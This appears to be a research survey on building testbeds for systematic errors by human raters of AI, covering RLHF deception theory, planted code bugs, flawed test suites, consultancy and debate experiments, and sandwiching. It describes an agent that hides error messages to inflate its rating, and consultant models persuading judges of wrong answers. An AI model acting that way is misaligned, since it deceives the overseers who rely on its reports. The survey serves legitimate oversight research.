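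Their central theorem is that a policy that looks best to the rater but is not truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy that does not look best. On average, the apparent return minus the true return equals overestimation minus underestimation. This difference is larger for the policy that RLHF selects, because its apparent return is higher and its true return is lower. Its overestimation must therefore be higher, its underestimation lower, or both. Higher overestimation together with a higher apparent return is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation together with a lower true return is overjustification.

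In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. The drivers are worth 1 point and CUDA another 10, while a failed CUDA installation loses 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. A hidden failure loses 6 points instead of 5. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. When the log mentions only the drivers, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there (worth 1) or hid a failure (worth 1 − 6 = −5), so the apparent return of such a log is −2.

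| Policy | True average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any errors | (11 − 4) / 2 = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | (11 − 5) / 2 = 3.0 | (11 − 2) / 2 = 4.5 |

The best policy logs errors, but hiding them looks better to the rater by one point, so RLHF selects the policy that hides them. This is deceptive inflation, and the rater overestimates the policy by 1.5 on average. The rater reasons sensibly from the log but has the wrong idea of how the agent behaves. Once the agent always hides its errors, every log that mentions only the drivers conceals a failure, but the rater still assumes that only half do. Studying the log for longer would not reveal this. Lang and colleagues note that the problem disappears if the rater knows exactly what policy the agent follows and reasons perfectly, which is hardly realistic.

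A more suspicious rater helps only sometimes. With these rewards, hiding errors no longer benefits the agent once the rater thinks that more than five in six such logs conceal a failure. But if the installation works only one time in ten, the agent should stop after the drivers, and a rater who suspects a hidden failure in nine out of ten such logs undervalues stopping. RLHF then produces overjustification by selecting an agent that tries the installation anyway and logs the likely failure to show that it has nothing to hide.

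Lang and colleagues also tested training that takes the rater's beliefs into account. It produced the best policy in three of four cases, but in the case from the table the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the comparisons cannot determine the value of each outcome separately. This mistake is useful for a testbed because it persists with more raters, more time and even a correct model of the rater. The gold label is also easy to obtain from the full record of the agent's actions. However, the experiments used a simulated rater and a seven-state environment, so they do not test whether a language model's activations would reveal the hidden failure.

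### Which errors would more time remove?

Pang and colleagues paid less for timed answers (about 33 cents each, including bonuses) than for untimed ones (about 73 cents). A researcher can also change the time limit without writing new questions. But the error rate can change even when the limit stays the same. Accuracy in the timed task rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because workers learned better ways to search. Labels collected over several weeks may therefore reflect quite different levels of rater skill.

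The direction of the errors can also vary with the task. Raters who checked quickly accepted the Belphins answer, but people who cannot find support for a claim may reject it instead. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) describes annotators who marked errors in short summaries of longer descriptions. Experts reviewed a sample and found that slightly over half of the marked passages contained no error. The researchers suspect that annotators marked information as wrong when they could not quickly find it in the source. Only 24% of the annotators passed the attention checks, so carelessness may also explain some of the mistaken marks. If the researchers are right, training on such labels would penalise true statements that are hard to look up, and a testbed that measured only the false positive rate would not detect the problem.

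The main weakness of a time limit is that it may produce errors that extra time would remove, while the errors that matter most for advanced AI are those people would make anyway. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) suggests that extra time helps some people much more than others. In the experiment, 393 people received conflicting documents and had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending a decision. Some could use a chatbot from the start, while others began alone or had no chatbot. The longer limit substantially improved the essays of people who began alone but did little for those who had the chatbot from the start. People's ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between conditions.

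Rating an answer differs from writing an essay, but a rater usually begins with the model's answer in front of them, which is closer to starting with the chatbot than to starting alone. Some mistakes that seem to come from haste may therefore persist when raters have more time, and raters may not notice them. A testbed could find these mistakes by giving comparable groups of raters the same items with a limit of one, five or thirty minutes, and recording which wrong answers are still common at thirty. A probe trained on the one-minute labels could then be scored separately on the mistakes that persist and those that more time corrects.

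## Code reviewers and hidden bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), experienced reviewers spent a median of about fifty minutes on each short program and still missed many of the bugs that other programmers had hidden there. Code is also convenient because the experimenter can run a program on a chosen input and see whether the output is right, without relying on a reviewer's opinion.

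One program in the study, written by GPT-4, was supposed to open a file only if it was inside a directory called /safedir. Its check came down to this:

```python
os.path.abspath(path).startswith("/safedir")
```

The first part works out the file's full path, and the second tests whether that path begins with the characters "/safedir". A reviewer might try the first three paths in this table.

| Path | Should the program open it? | Does it? |
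|---|---|---|
| /safedir/notes.txt | Yes | Yes |
| /etc/passwd | No | No |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | No | No |
| /safedir-old/passwords.txt | No | Yes |

The third path uses two dots to lead back out of the directory, a well-known trick that the program handles correctly. The fourth path is in a different directory whose name starts with the same characters. Most reviewers would probably think of only the first three tests and accept the program, so accepting it is a plausible systematic error. Running the fourth test reveals the error, but someone has to think of that test first.

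### Bugs that people planted

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know whether language models could help people review code. They took answers from ChatGPT's training pipeline that were largely Python code, and paid contractors to edit subtle bugs into them. The contractors came from the same pool that rated ChatGPT's answers, and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. For each bug, the contractors wrote an explanation as if they had caught it in a review. They also ran an AI reviewer on the altered code, and were told to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this requirement strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

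Contractors from the same pool then reviewed the altered programs, and they could run the code and look things up. ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model the researchers trained to critique code, both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The researchers thought the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, then because they didn't know particular programming libraries, and finally because some bugs were hard to find. Gaps in knowledge are the most useful of these for a testbed, since reviewers who don't know a library are likely to miss the same bug. The models also reported more trivial or non-existent problems than people did.

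For comparison, McAleese and colleagues collected natural errors from ordinary ChatGPT ratings, choosing programs where a rater had given a low score and described a clear problem. These bugs were less severe than the planted ones and easier for people to catch. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on this set, compared with more than 80% for model critiques on planted bugs. Because a rater had already caught every bug in the natural set, it left out the errors that mislead raters, which are the ones a testbed needs. The comparison therefore doesn't show that natural bugs are generally easier to catch.

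CriticGPT also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, which made up most of its training data. A probe trained on planted bugs could develop the same blind spots.

The researchers found more direct evidence of missed natural errors in ChatGPT's training data. They ran CriticGPT on answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the answer had a flaw serious enough to lower its rating substantially. Without critiques, second contractors gave "flawless" answers similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the critic's contribution, because the 24% appears to cover only answers that it had flagged. Some contractors may also have accepted mistaken critiques, and there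 were no gold labels to check this. Still, the 6% suggests that a second person of similar skill often repeats the first person's judgment, whether or not it is right.

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to a testbed for internal signals. The researchers sampled many solutions to difficult programming-competition problems from a model and used test suites to find one that passed and one that failed for each problem. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. They struggled on the harder problems, and the AI critiques did not help significantly. The errors were natural, the gold labels came from tests, and nobody had removed the bugs that reviewers miss. The weakness is that the model needed many attempts to produce a passing solution, so it may not have been able to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones either.

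These results describe models and tasks from 2024. The tasks used short, single-file programs, whereas current tests often ask a model to change a large existing project. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* (2026) reports that leading models' pass rate on one such test, SWE-Bench Pro, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. McAleese and colleagues did not release their dataset, but they suggested that models rather than people could plant the bugs, and later researchers have done so. *SWE-ABS* (2026) uses models to write plausible but wrong changes to real projects, and *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) trains models to write bugs that behave like real ones. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides natural and prompted errors that experts have checked, and one of its five datasets covers coding.

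### Do planted bugs behave like real ones?

Software engineers have studied this question for decades, because they use artificial bugs to judge how good their tests are. They usually make the bugs by rule, for example by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" or deleting a line, and call each altered program a mutant. Andrews and two co-authors (2005) found that mutants resembled real faults, while bugs that people planted by hand seemed harder to detect. That fits McAleese and colleagues' finding, though the 2005 study measured detection by tests, not by human reviewers.

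Just, Jalali and colleagues ran a much larger study, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), with 357 real faults from five Java projects and 230,000 generated mutants. For each fault, they compared the project's tests with and without a test that exposed it. If adding the test caught at least one more mutant, they counted the fault as coupled to the mutants. This was true of 73% of the faults. Better rules for making mutants might have covered about another 10%, but no obvious rule would have worked for the remaining 17%. Most of those faults came from a wrong algorithm, which no small edit to the correct program would reproduce.

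Another of the uncoupled faults is a real bug that looks like correct code. A program tested whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them and checking whether the product was zero. This works in ordinary arithmetic, but a computer that stores whole numbers in 32 bits gets zero when it multiplies 65,536 by itself. A reviewer who reasons mathematically or tries a few small numbers would accept the code.

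Just and colleagues also found that test suites that caught more mutants were better at catching real faults. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, showed that suite size explained much of this relationship, since larger suites tend to catch more mutants and more real faults. The correlations mostly ranged from 0.35 to 0.75 when suite size varied, but fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 among suites of equal size.

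They also compared individual mutants with real faults. Let *M* be the set of tests that a mutant fails and *B* the set that the real bug fails. Their similarity, called the Ochiai coefficient, is

|*M* ∩ *B*| / √(|*M*| × |*B*|)

If the mutant fails four tests, the bug fails nine, and three tests are common to both, the similarity is 3 / √(4 × 9) = 0.5. Only about 1% of mutants scored above 0.5, but for half of the real bugs, the most similar mutant scored at least 0.9. A builder who picks mutants at random will get mostly poor imitations, though good ones are often available.

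Language models produce coupled mutants more often than rule-based tools do. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on 851 real bugs, and counted a mutant as coupled if it failed at least one of the tests that exposed the real bug. The share of coupled mutants was 23.5% and 38.9% for two rule-based tools, and up to 52.0% for methods that used language models. This standard is lenient. Even with the best method, only 11.8% of mutants failed all the tests that exposed the real bug and no others. Language models also wrote more code that would not run, and slightly more mutants that behaved exactly like the original program, which a testbed would mislabel as wrong.

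None of this evidence shows whether people overlook planted and real bugs equally often. Two bugs can cause the same tests to fail even though one is obvious in the code and the other is not. To find out, an experimenter would have to show reviewers both planted and real bugs without telling them which is which. People paid to review planted bugs may also learn what to look for. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) reports that developers who regularly saw mutants began to write stronger tests in anticipation of them.

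### When the tests are wrong

Passing a test suite shows only that a program gave the expected results on the chosen inputs. HumanEval, the set of programming problems mentioned earlier, originally had few tests for each problem. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, introduced EvalPlus, which made HumanEval's test suites about 80 times larger. Models' measured pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%, because the old tests had accepted many wrong programs.

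The same thing happens with larger tasks. SWE-bench gives a model reported problems from real software projects and runs each project's tests on the model's patch (a change to the code). *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that patches can pass all the developers' tests and still be wrong. Of the patches that were certainly wrong, 36.4% were wrong because they made faulty extra changes to the program's behaviour.

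*SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these tasks. It first added tests for parts of the changed code that existing tests never ran. It then had models write wrong patches that the tests still accepted, and added tests to reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the new suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) notes that all 30 AI systems in the comparison changed rank.

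An error rate of that size could reverse the result of a testbed. Suppose 100 programs pass a weak test suite, but 20 contain a bug it misses. Reviewers accept all 100, while an internal signal rejects exactly the 20 faulty ones. If the weak suite supplies the gold labels, the reviewers score 100% and the signal 80%. If a suite that catches the 20 bugs supplies them, the reviewers score 80% and the signal 100%. This could easily happen in practice, since test writers and reviewers are likely to think of the same obvious cases.

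Tests can also reject correct programs. Three experts had reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified, partly to remove this problem. OpenAI later audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved, and explained the results in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026). *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks, about 82 of them, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 tasks are 16% of the full 500. The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, and faulty tests are one possible reason for that trouble.

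Often the test requires a detail that the task never mentions. If the tests call a function by the name "load_config", a working program that names it "read_config" will fail. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, found that 25 of a benchmark's 98 graded stages had a test that depended on a name or file path the model could not infer. The parts of the software affected by such tests failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without them. In a testbed, these tests would penalise reviewers for accepting good programs. They would also favour any signal that tracks how closely a program resembles the original developers' version, whether or not the program works.

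Stricter tests can make this problem worse. Before reporting its main results, *SWE-ABS* checked all 500 tasks by hand and found that for 53 of them, some of the new tests required behaviour specific to the reference solution. It revised or removed these tests, but some of the 2,184 rejected patches may still be correct.

A replacement benchmark also needs checking. OpenAI encouraged people to switch to SWE-Bench Pro. In the audit for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), AI agents compared the original benchmark's instructions with its tests, examined failed attempts, and flagged 200 of the 731 tasks. The new version keeps 642 tasks, some after repairs.

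### Building a set of programs

Short, self-contained problems are probably better than large projects for testing reviewers. A builder can state the function's name and expected behaviour in full, which avoids most hidden requirements. Ding found almost no hidden requirements in benchmarks whose designers had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests.

The builder can then enlarge the test suite by fuzzing, which means running a program on thousands of generated inputs, and compare the outputs with those of a trusted reference solution. For the file-opening program above, it is better to start from valid inputs and change them slightly, for instance by adding a few characters to a directory name, because random text almost never begins with "/safedir". The program may be correct even when the outputs differ, since the reference may contain the error, or the task may allow several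 right answers, such as any of the shortest routes between two places. Somebody should therefore inspect a sample of the disagreements, and also try the tests on several correct solutions that work in different ways.

The set should include both planted and natural bugs. To find natural bugs, the builder should sample a model's programs and test all of them, rather than collect bugs that reviewers have reported. For planted bugs, the builder should run the tests on both the original program and the altered one, because a model-written original may already have bugs. The original and altered versions should also stay in the same split when the builder divides the data for training and testing a probe. Otherwise, the probe could recognise a program from its training data instead of detecting whether the new version works.

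It also helps to record what each bug is, where it is, and at least one input that exposes it. A reviewer may correctly reject a faulty program because of a problem that doesn't exist, and an accept-or-reject label would not show this. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug. Researchers can also use the record to see which kinds of bug most reviewers miss, and whether the internal signal detects those bugs or only the ones reviewers also catch.

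### What the internal signals found

None of the planted-bug studies above compared an internal signal with human reviewers on the same programs. McAleese and colleagues came closest when they trained language models on examples of good and bad code to estimate the probability that a program was good. Small models had trouble detecting the planted bugs, and larger ones did better. The researchers used these classifiers partly to check that the bugs were not trivial to detect. Because the classifiers were trained on known labels, they amount to a knowledge check.

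In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critic models still pointed out the planted bug about 54% of the time. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a classifier was not enough to extract the model's knowledge. Critics also have an advantage, because a critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the right one. Even so, a classifier's failure on code is weak evidence that the model cannot find the bug, and a builder should also have the model write a critique before concluding that it lacks the knowledge.

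Other experiments have only some of the necessary parts. Ye and colleagues graded database queries by running them, but used small models as the unreliable raters and did not examine the larger model's internal state. Wen, Zhong and colleagues also tested misled reviewers on programming problems, and found that a probe for detecting deliberate deception did not generalize to the misleading outputs of their RLHF-trained models. That probe was trained on models taught to deceive on purpose, so its failure does not rule out that a probe trained on ordinary correct and faulty programs might work.

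## Judges who hear persuasive cases for wrong answers

In other experiments, an adviser argues for the wrong answer, so the judge's mistake is encouraged, unlike that of a reviewer who misses a bug. The judge must choose between two answers to a question without seeing the evidence, usually a long story, and relies on the adviser, who has read it.

In consultancy, the judge hears from a single adviser, the consultant, whose side is chosen at random, so it argues for the wrong answer half the time. In debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and researchers have mostly used consultancy as a baseline for it. Consultancy is more useful than debate for testing internal signals, because a consultant defending the wrong answer pushes the judge towards an answer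 known to be wrong. The situation is also common, since, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

### Advisers who had read the story

The early experiments took questions from QuALITY and kept two options for each, the right answer and a tempting wrong one. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for both. Online workers had 90 seconds with the story, the two arguments and short excerpts the writers had chosen. Workers who saw arguments always saw both, so the experiment doesn't show how a wrong argument would affect them without the opposing one. Workers with only the story answered 63% to 70% of questions correctly, depending on how the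 researchers had picked the wrong option. Accuracy was 72% to 74% with the excerpts added, and 68% to 72% with both the excerpts and the arguments.

The same group added written rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) and let judges abstain. Judges chose the wrong answer 20.7% of the time with arguments and rebuttals, compared with 17.5% without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the incentive to abstain was weak, judges who read arguments were more often confident in a wrong answer.

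In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could not read the story. Their advisers, many of them from a university debate team, could show them short quotes that the software certified as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 60%. When GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 lied badly and judges noticed. A consultant that argues this poorly for the wrong answer is little use for a testbed, because it rarely misleads judges.

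Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made GPT-4 Turbo more persuasive by having it write 16 versions of each argument and having a copy without access to the story pick the one most likely to convince a judge. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no adviser, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate.

The 78% accuracy is an average over right and wrong consultants, but it bounds how well judges did against wrong ones. Let *a* be the share of right consultants whose answer the judge accepts, and *b* the share of wrong ones. With equal numbers of each, accuracy is (*a* + 1 − *b*) / 2, so *a* − *b* is 2 × 0.78 − 1 = 0.56. Since *a* cannot exceed 1, *b* is at most 0.44, and judges facing a wrong consultant were right at least 56% of the time. Their accuracy in those cases was also below 78%, because they did better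 with right consultants. AI judges averaged 54% accuracy in consultancy, so they accepted right consultants only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. They became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive, because the consultants improved most at defending wrong answers.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used AI judges on nine tasks. In three of them, the consultant had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, both had the same material, and the judge's only disadvantage was usually being a weaker model. They also tried *open consultancy*, in which the consultant argues for whichever answer it would choose. The consultant chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, but judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong.

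| Experiment | What the judge lacked | Aids | Judge accuracy when the only adviser was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | Time to read the story | Excerpts, and arguments for both answers | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues, human consultants | The story | Verified quotes and questions | 60% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 consultants | The story | Verified quotes and questions | 87% |
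| Khan and colleagues, human judges | The story | Verified quotes and questions | Between 56% and 78% |
| Kenton and colleagues, AI judges | An article, or ability | Questions, plus verified quotes if there was an article | Lower when the consultant chose the wrong side itself than when the researchers assigned it |

Much of a consultant's ability to mislead comes from having no one argue the other side. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares a single consultant with two who argue for opposite answers without replying to each other. On easy questions, judges were right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate that included rebuttals. On hard questions the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%, so the second consultant helped and rebuttals helped further.

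### What verified quotes change

In the experiments by Khan, Kenton and their colleagues, software compared each quote with the story and marked it as verified if the words matched exactly. Without this check, a consultant can invent a scene that supports its answer, and a judge who hasn't seen the story cannot tell. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges were less accurate when they saw arguments without quotes, and most accurate when they saw only the quotes. Kenton and colleagues take this as a sign that the checking tool helps judges find the truth more than the arguments do. They doubt that people supervising very capable systems would have an equivalent tool.

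Verifying quotes stops a consultant from inventing them, but the consultant can still leave evidence out. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of every consultancy that human judges got wrong. In 74% of them, the judge failed to get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In only 14%, the judge went along with a consultant who offered no plausible evidence. Michael and colleagues found that judges failed to get key evidence in 52% of their misjudged consultancies. A judge can ask for contrary evidence, but if none appears, the consultant may be hiding it or it may not exist.

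A probe that scores statements one at a time could catch an invented quote, because the quote is a false statement. If the quotes are genuine, however, every statement in the argument may be true except the conclusion. A researcher should therefore label the conclusion separately from the statements supporting it, and check which of them the probe responds to.

Quotes can also produce errors with a simple pattern. In the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, when workers saw arguments as well as excerpts, each extra excerpt for an answer raised the share choosing it by 4.2 percentage points, and every ten extra words of argument raised it by about 1.2 points. A model trained on these verdicts could learn to favour the answer with more quotes and a longer argument, whether or not it was right.

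### Agent score difference

A judge's accuracy depends partly on how often the adviser is right. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) illustrate this in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* with a judge who believes everything. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on some school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. Such a judge would have been just as accurate without checking anything.

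They propose measuring how much an adviser gains by arguing for the truth. Let *p*(true) be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an adviser has argued for it, and *p*(false) the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an adviser has argued for that one. The agent score difference is

ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they don't have to add up to one. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both are 1 and the ASD is zero. A negative ASD would mean that the adviser does better by arguing for the false answer, so training on the judge's verdicts would reward it for doing so.

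In their experiments, Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on squared errors, which avoids infinite values when a probability is zero. Their version equals 2 × (*p*(true) − *p*(false)), so it ranges from −2 to 2. If a judge only accepts or rejects each answer, this measure is twice the gap in acceptance rates calculated above, or about 1.1 for Khan's human judges in consultancy and 0.16 for the AI judges.

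They tested 100 school mathematics problems with a small model, GPT-4o mini, as the judge.

| What the judge heard | ASD (squared-error version) |
|---|---|
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| No adviser | 1.24 |
| One argument, with no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Sudhir and colleagues conclude that questioning the adviser makes a judge easier to manipulate. That may be right, but some of the gap may come from differences in the instructions. The researchers told consultants, the advisers whom judges could question, that their sole goal was to convince the judge and that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct. Advisers who gave one argument had the same instructions as the debaters, which were to make the best case for the assigned answer and give a plausible reading of the question that would make it right.

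The ASD also doesn't show whether the judge was misled. On the squared-error version, a judge who assigns a probability of 0.9 to true answers and 0.8 to false ones scores 0.2, as does a judge who assigns 0.2 and 0.1. The first usually believes false answers, while the second distrusts every adviser. Only the first makes the errors a testbed needs, so the testbed's builder should also report *p*(false).

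### Beliefs the judge already held

Old science fiction stories are useful because few judges know anything about them. In 91% of the sessions that Michael and colleagues checked, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Real raters usually have some opinion about the subject or the model, and may be wrong before they read any argument.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes an experiment in which people took an online quiz for a reward while chatting with a persuader. The persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with a financial incentive, tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders in both directions, raising quiz-takers' accuracy when it argued for right answers and lowering it when it argued for wrong ones. Claude's influence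 weakened over repeated conversations, but the human persuaders' influence did not. The researchers suggest that Claude may have been more persuasive because it expressed more conviction.

A judge may also start out trusting the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that a model was usually but not always correct. In their first study, 192 people discussed hard questions with GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. Half first read arguments that GPT-4 had written for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy on questions where GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Extra effort can therefore strengthen a mistake if people look for evidence to support an answer they already have.

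Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, looked at beliefs about the subject itself. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims were true. The gold labels came from experts who had checked the claims against scientific articles. Each judge answered once, discussed the claim with a GPT-4o consultant or watched a debate, and answered again. These are the 230 sessions in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer, with counts worked out from the published percentages:

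| Judge's first answer | Right at the end | Wrong at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 69 | 71 | 140 |
| Wrong | 17 | 73 | 90 |
| Total | 86 | 144 | 230 |

Accuracy fell from 61% to 37%. Of the 144 final errors, 73 were present before the consultant said anything and 71 appeared afterwards. In a testbed that recorded only the final answers, all 144 would look like the result of a persuasive argument.

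The argument may not have caused all 71 new errors either. When the consultant agreed with a judge's correct first answer, the judge still switched to the wrong one in 14 of 135 sessions, or about 10%. If judges switched at that rate for reasons unrelated to the argument, such switches would account for about 15 of the 71 errors. A comparison group that answered twice without a consultant would give a better estimate.

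A judge's general outlook predicted these errors poorly. In the consultancy sessions, mainstream judges' first answers were correct on 63% of claims and sceptics' on 59%. But when a consultant arguing for the wrong answer challenged a correct first answer, mainstream judges abandoned it 61% of the time and sceptics 39%. A researcher studying false beliefs should therefore record each judge's first answer to each claim instead of labelling whole groups as misinformed.

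The two kinds of error also test a probe differently. A model could predict a popular misconception from the claim alone, because it has read text by many people who hold it. To predict an error caused by persuasion, the model has to judge how convincing a particular argument is. A probe might avoid copying one kind of error and still copy the other, so researchers should score them separately.

### When the adviser has instructions to be wrong

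In most of these experiments, the researchers tell the adviser which answer to defend. In ordinary training, a model gets no such instruction and defends a wrong answer because it is mistaken or because raters have rewarded similar answers before. Michael and colleagues present consultancy as a deliberate worst case of RLHF, in which the model is sometimes dishonest and the rater cannot tell. This setup is reasonable for testing whether judges can resist a misleading argument, but testing a probe also depends on what happens inside the model that makes the argument.

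Khan and colleagues recommend giving the adviser the same prompt whether its side is right or wrong, partly because models trained to be honest tend to concede if they learn that their answer is false. The prompt therefore doesn't tell the model to deceive anyone. However, the model has the story and may work out that its side is wrong. Its activations could then represent the truth, the side it has to defend, and the conflict between them.

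Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B:

| Correct answer | Assigned side | Is A correct? | Is the consultant defending A? | Is the consultant's answer correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A | B | Yes | No | No |
| B | A | No | Yes | No |
| B | B | No | No | Yes |

A researcher might train a probe on the last column to detect when a consultant's answer is correct. If the model knows the right answer, that column also shows whether its instructions agree with what it knows. The probe could score perfectly by detecting a conflict between the two, but fail on a model that has no such instructions. The deception probe that Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried may have failed for a similar reason.

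Training a probe on whether A is correct avoids this problem, because the assigned side is random and therefore independent of the truth. But if the labels come from the judges, another problem arises. In the consultancies run by Rahman and colleagues, the judge's final answer matched the consultant's side in 73% of sessions and the truth in 60%. A probe trained on those answers would therefore fit them better by detecting the assigned side than the truth. Raters in ordinary training may also tend to accept the answer in front of them, so this shortcut is partly realistic. But explicitly instructing the model to argue a side probably makes the shortcut easier for a probe to find, since the model has to represent its side throughout the conversation.

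None of these experiments measured the consultant's internal state, so it is still unknown how much the instruction to argue for one side affects a probe. A researcher could test this by running each question twice, with the consultant assigned to opposite sides. A probe that tracks the truth should give the same verdict on answer A both times, while one that tracks the instruction will reverse its verdict. The researcher could also probe a fresh copy of the model that is given the story and question but no side to defend, then compare the result with the judge's verdict on the consultant's argument.

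In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to argue for instead of being assigned one. Recchia and colleagues likewise used wrong answers that GPT-4 had reached by itself. But a model that chooses a wrong answer may not know the right one. Errors can also be scarce. Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions per task, and in the tasks with a hidden article their consultant chose the wrong answer on about 12% of them, or roughly 15 per task. Checking whether the model knew the right answer would probably exclude some of those.

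## Questions beyond the rater's knowledge

Most judges in the debate experiments could have found the answer by reading the story. Reading the full question helps a rater much less if they have never studied contract law, because the subject takes years to learn. Exams provide many such questions with an answer key, and giving raters a few extra minutes should prevent few of their mistakes.

### Exam questions with a chat assistant

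Bowman and colleagues tried sandwiching on two tasks. One used MMLU, multiple-choice questions drawn mostly from practice exams for school pupils, undergraduates and professionals. The other used QuALITY and allowed five minutes per question, enough to search a story but not to read it. Participants could question a chat assistant freely, and could reset the conversation so that the assistant no longer saw its earlier answers. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

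| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people voting, weighted by confidence | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, using the best of 20 chains of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the assistant, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

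People working with the assistant did better than either did alone, partly because their strengths differed. On the exam questions, participants learned to trust the assistant's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. But the assistant was hardly better than the people it was supposed to surpass. When asked directly, it matched one person on MMLU, and at its best it matched the vote of four people.

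The averages also leave out one of the five people who worked on each task. Without help, one of the two excluded people scored 84% on the exam questions and the other scored 89% on the stories, both well above the assistant. Bowman and colleagues could not rule out cheating but thought the two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. Removing them kept the raters below the model, as sandwiching requires. Researchers have to measure whether recruits are non-experts at a task, since two of these ten were not.

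With the assistant, participants' average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. Much of this increase was justified, because their accuracy rose too. Average confidence with the assistant was close to accuracy on QuALITY and about five percentage points too high on MMLU. The overconfidence is clearer in the answers the group was surest of. The weighted vote reached its maximum confidence of 99% on 84 MMLU questions and 89 QuALITY questions, but was right on only 81% and 88% of them. That is about 16 and 11 mistakes, when we would expect about one in each set at 99% confidence.

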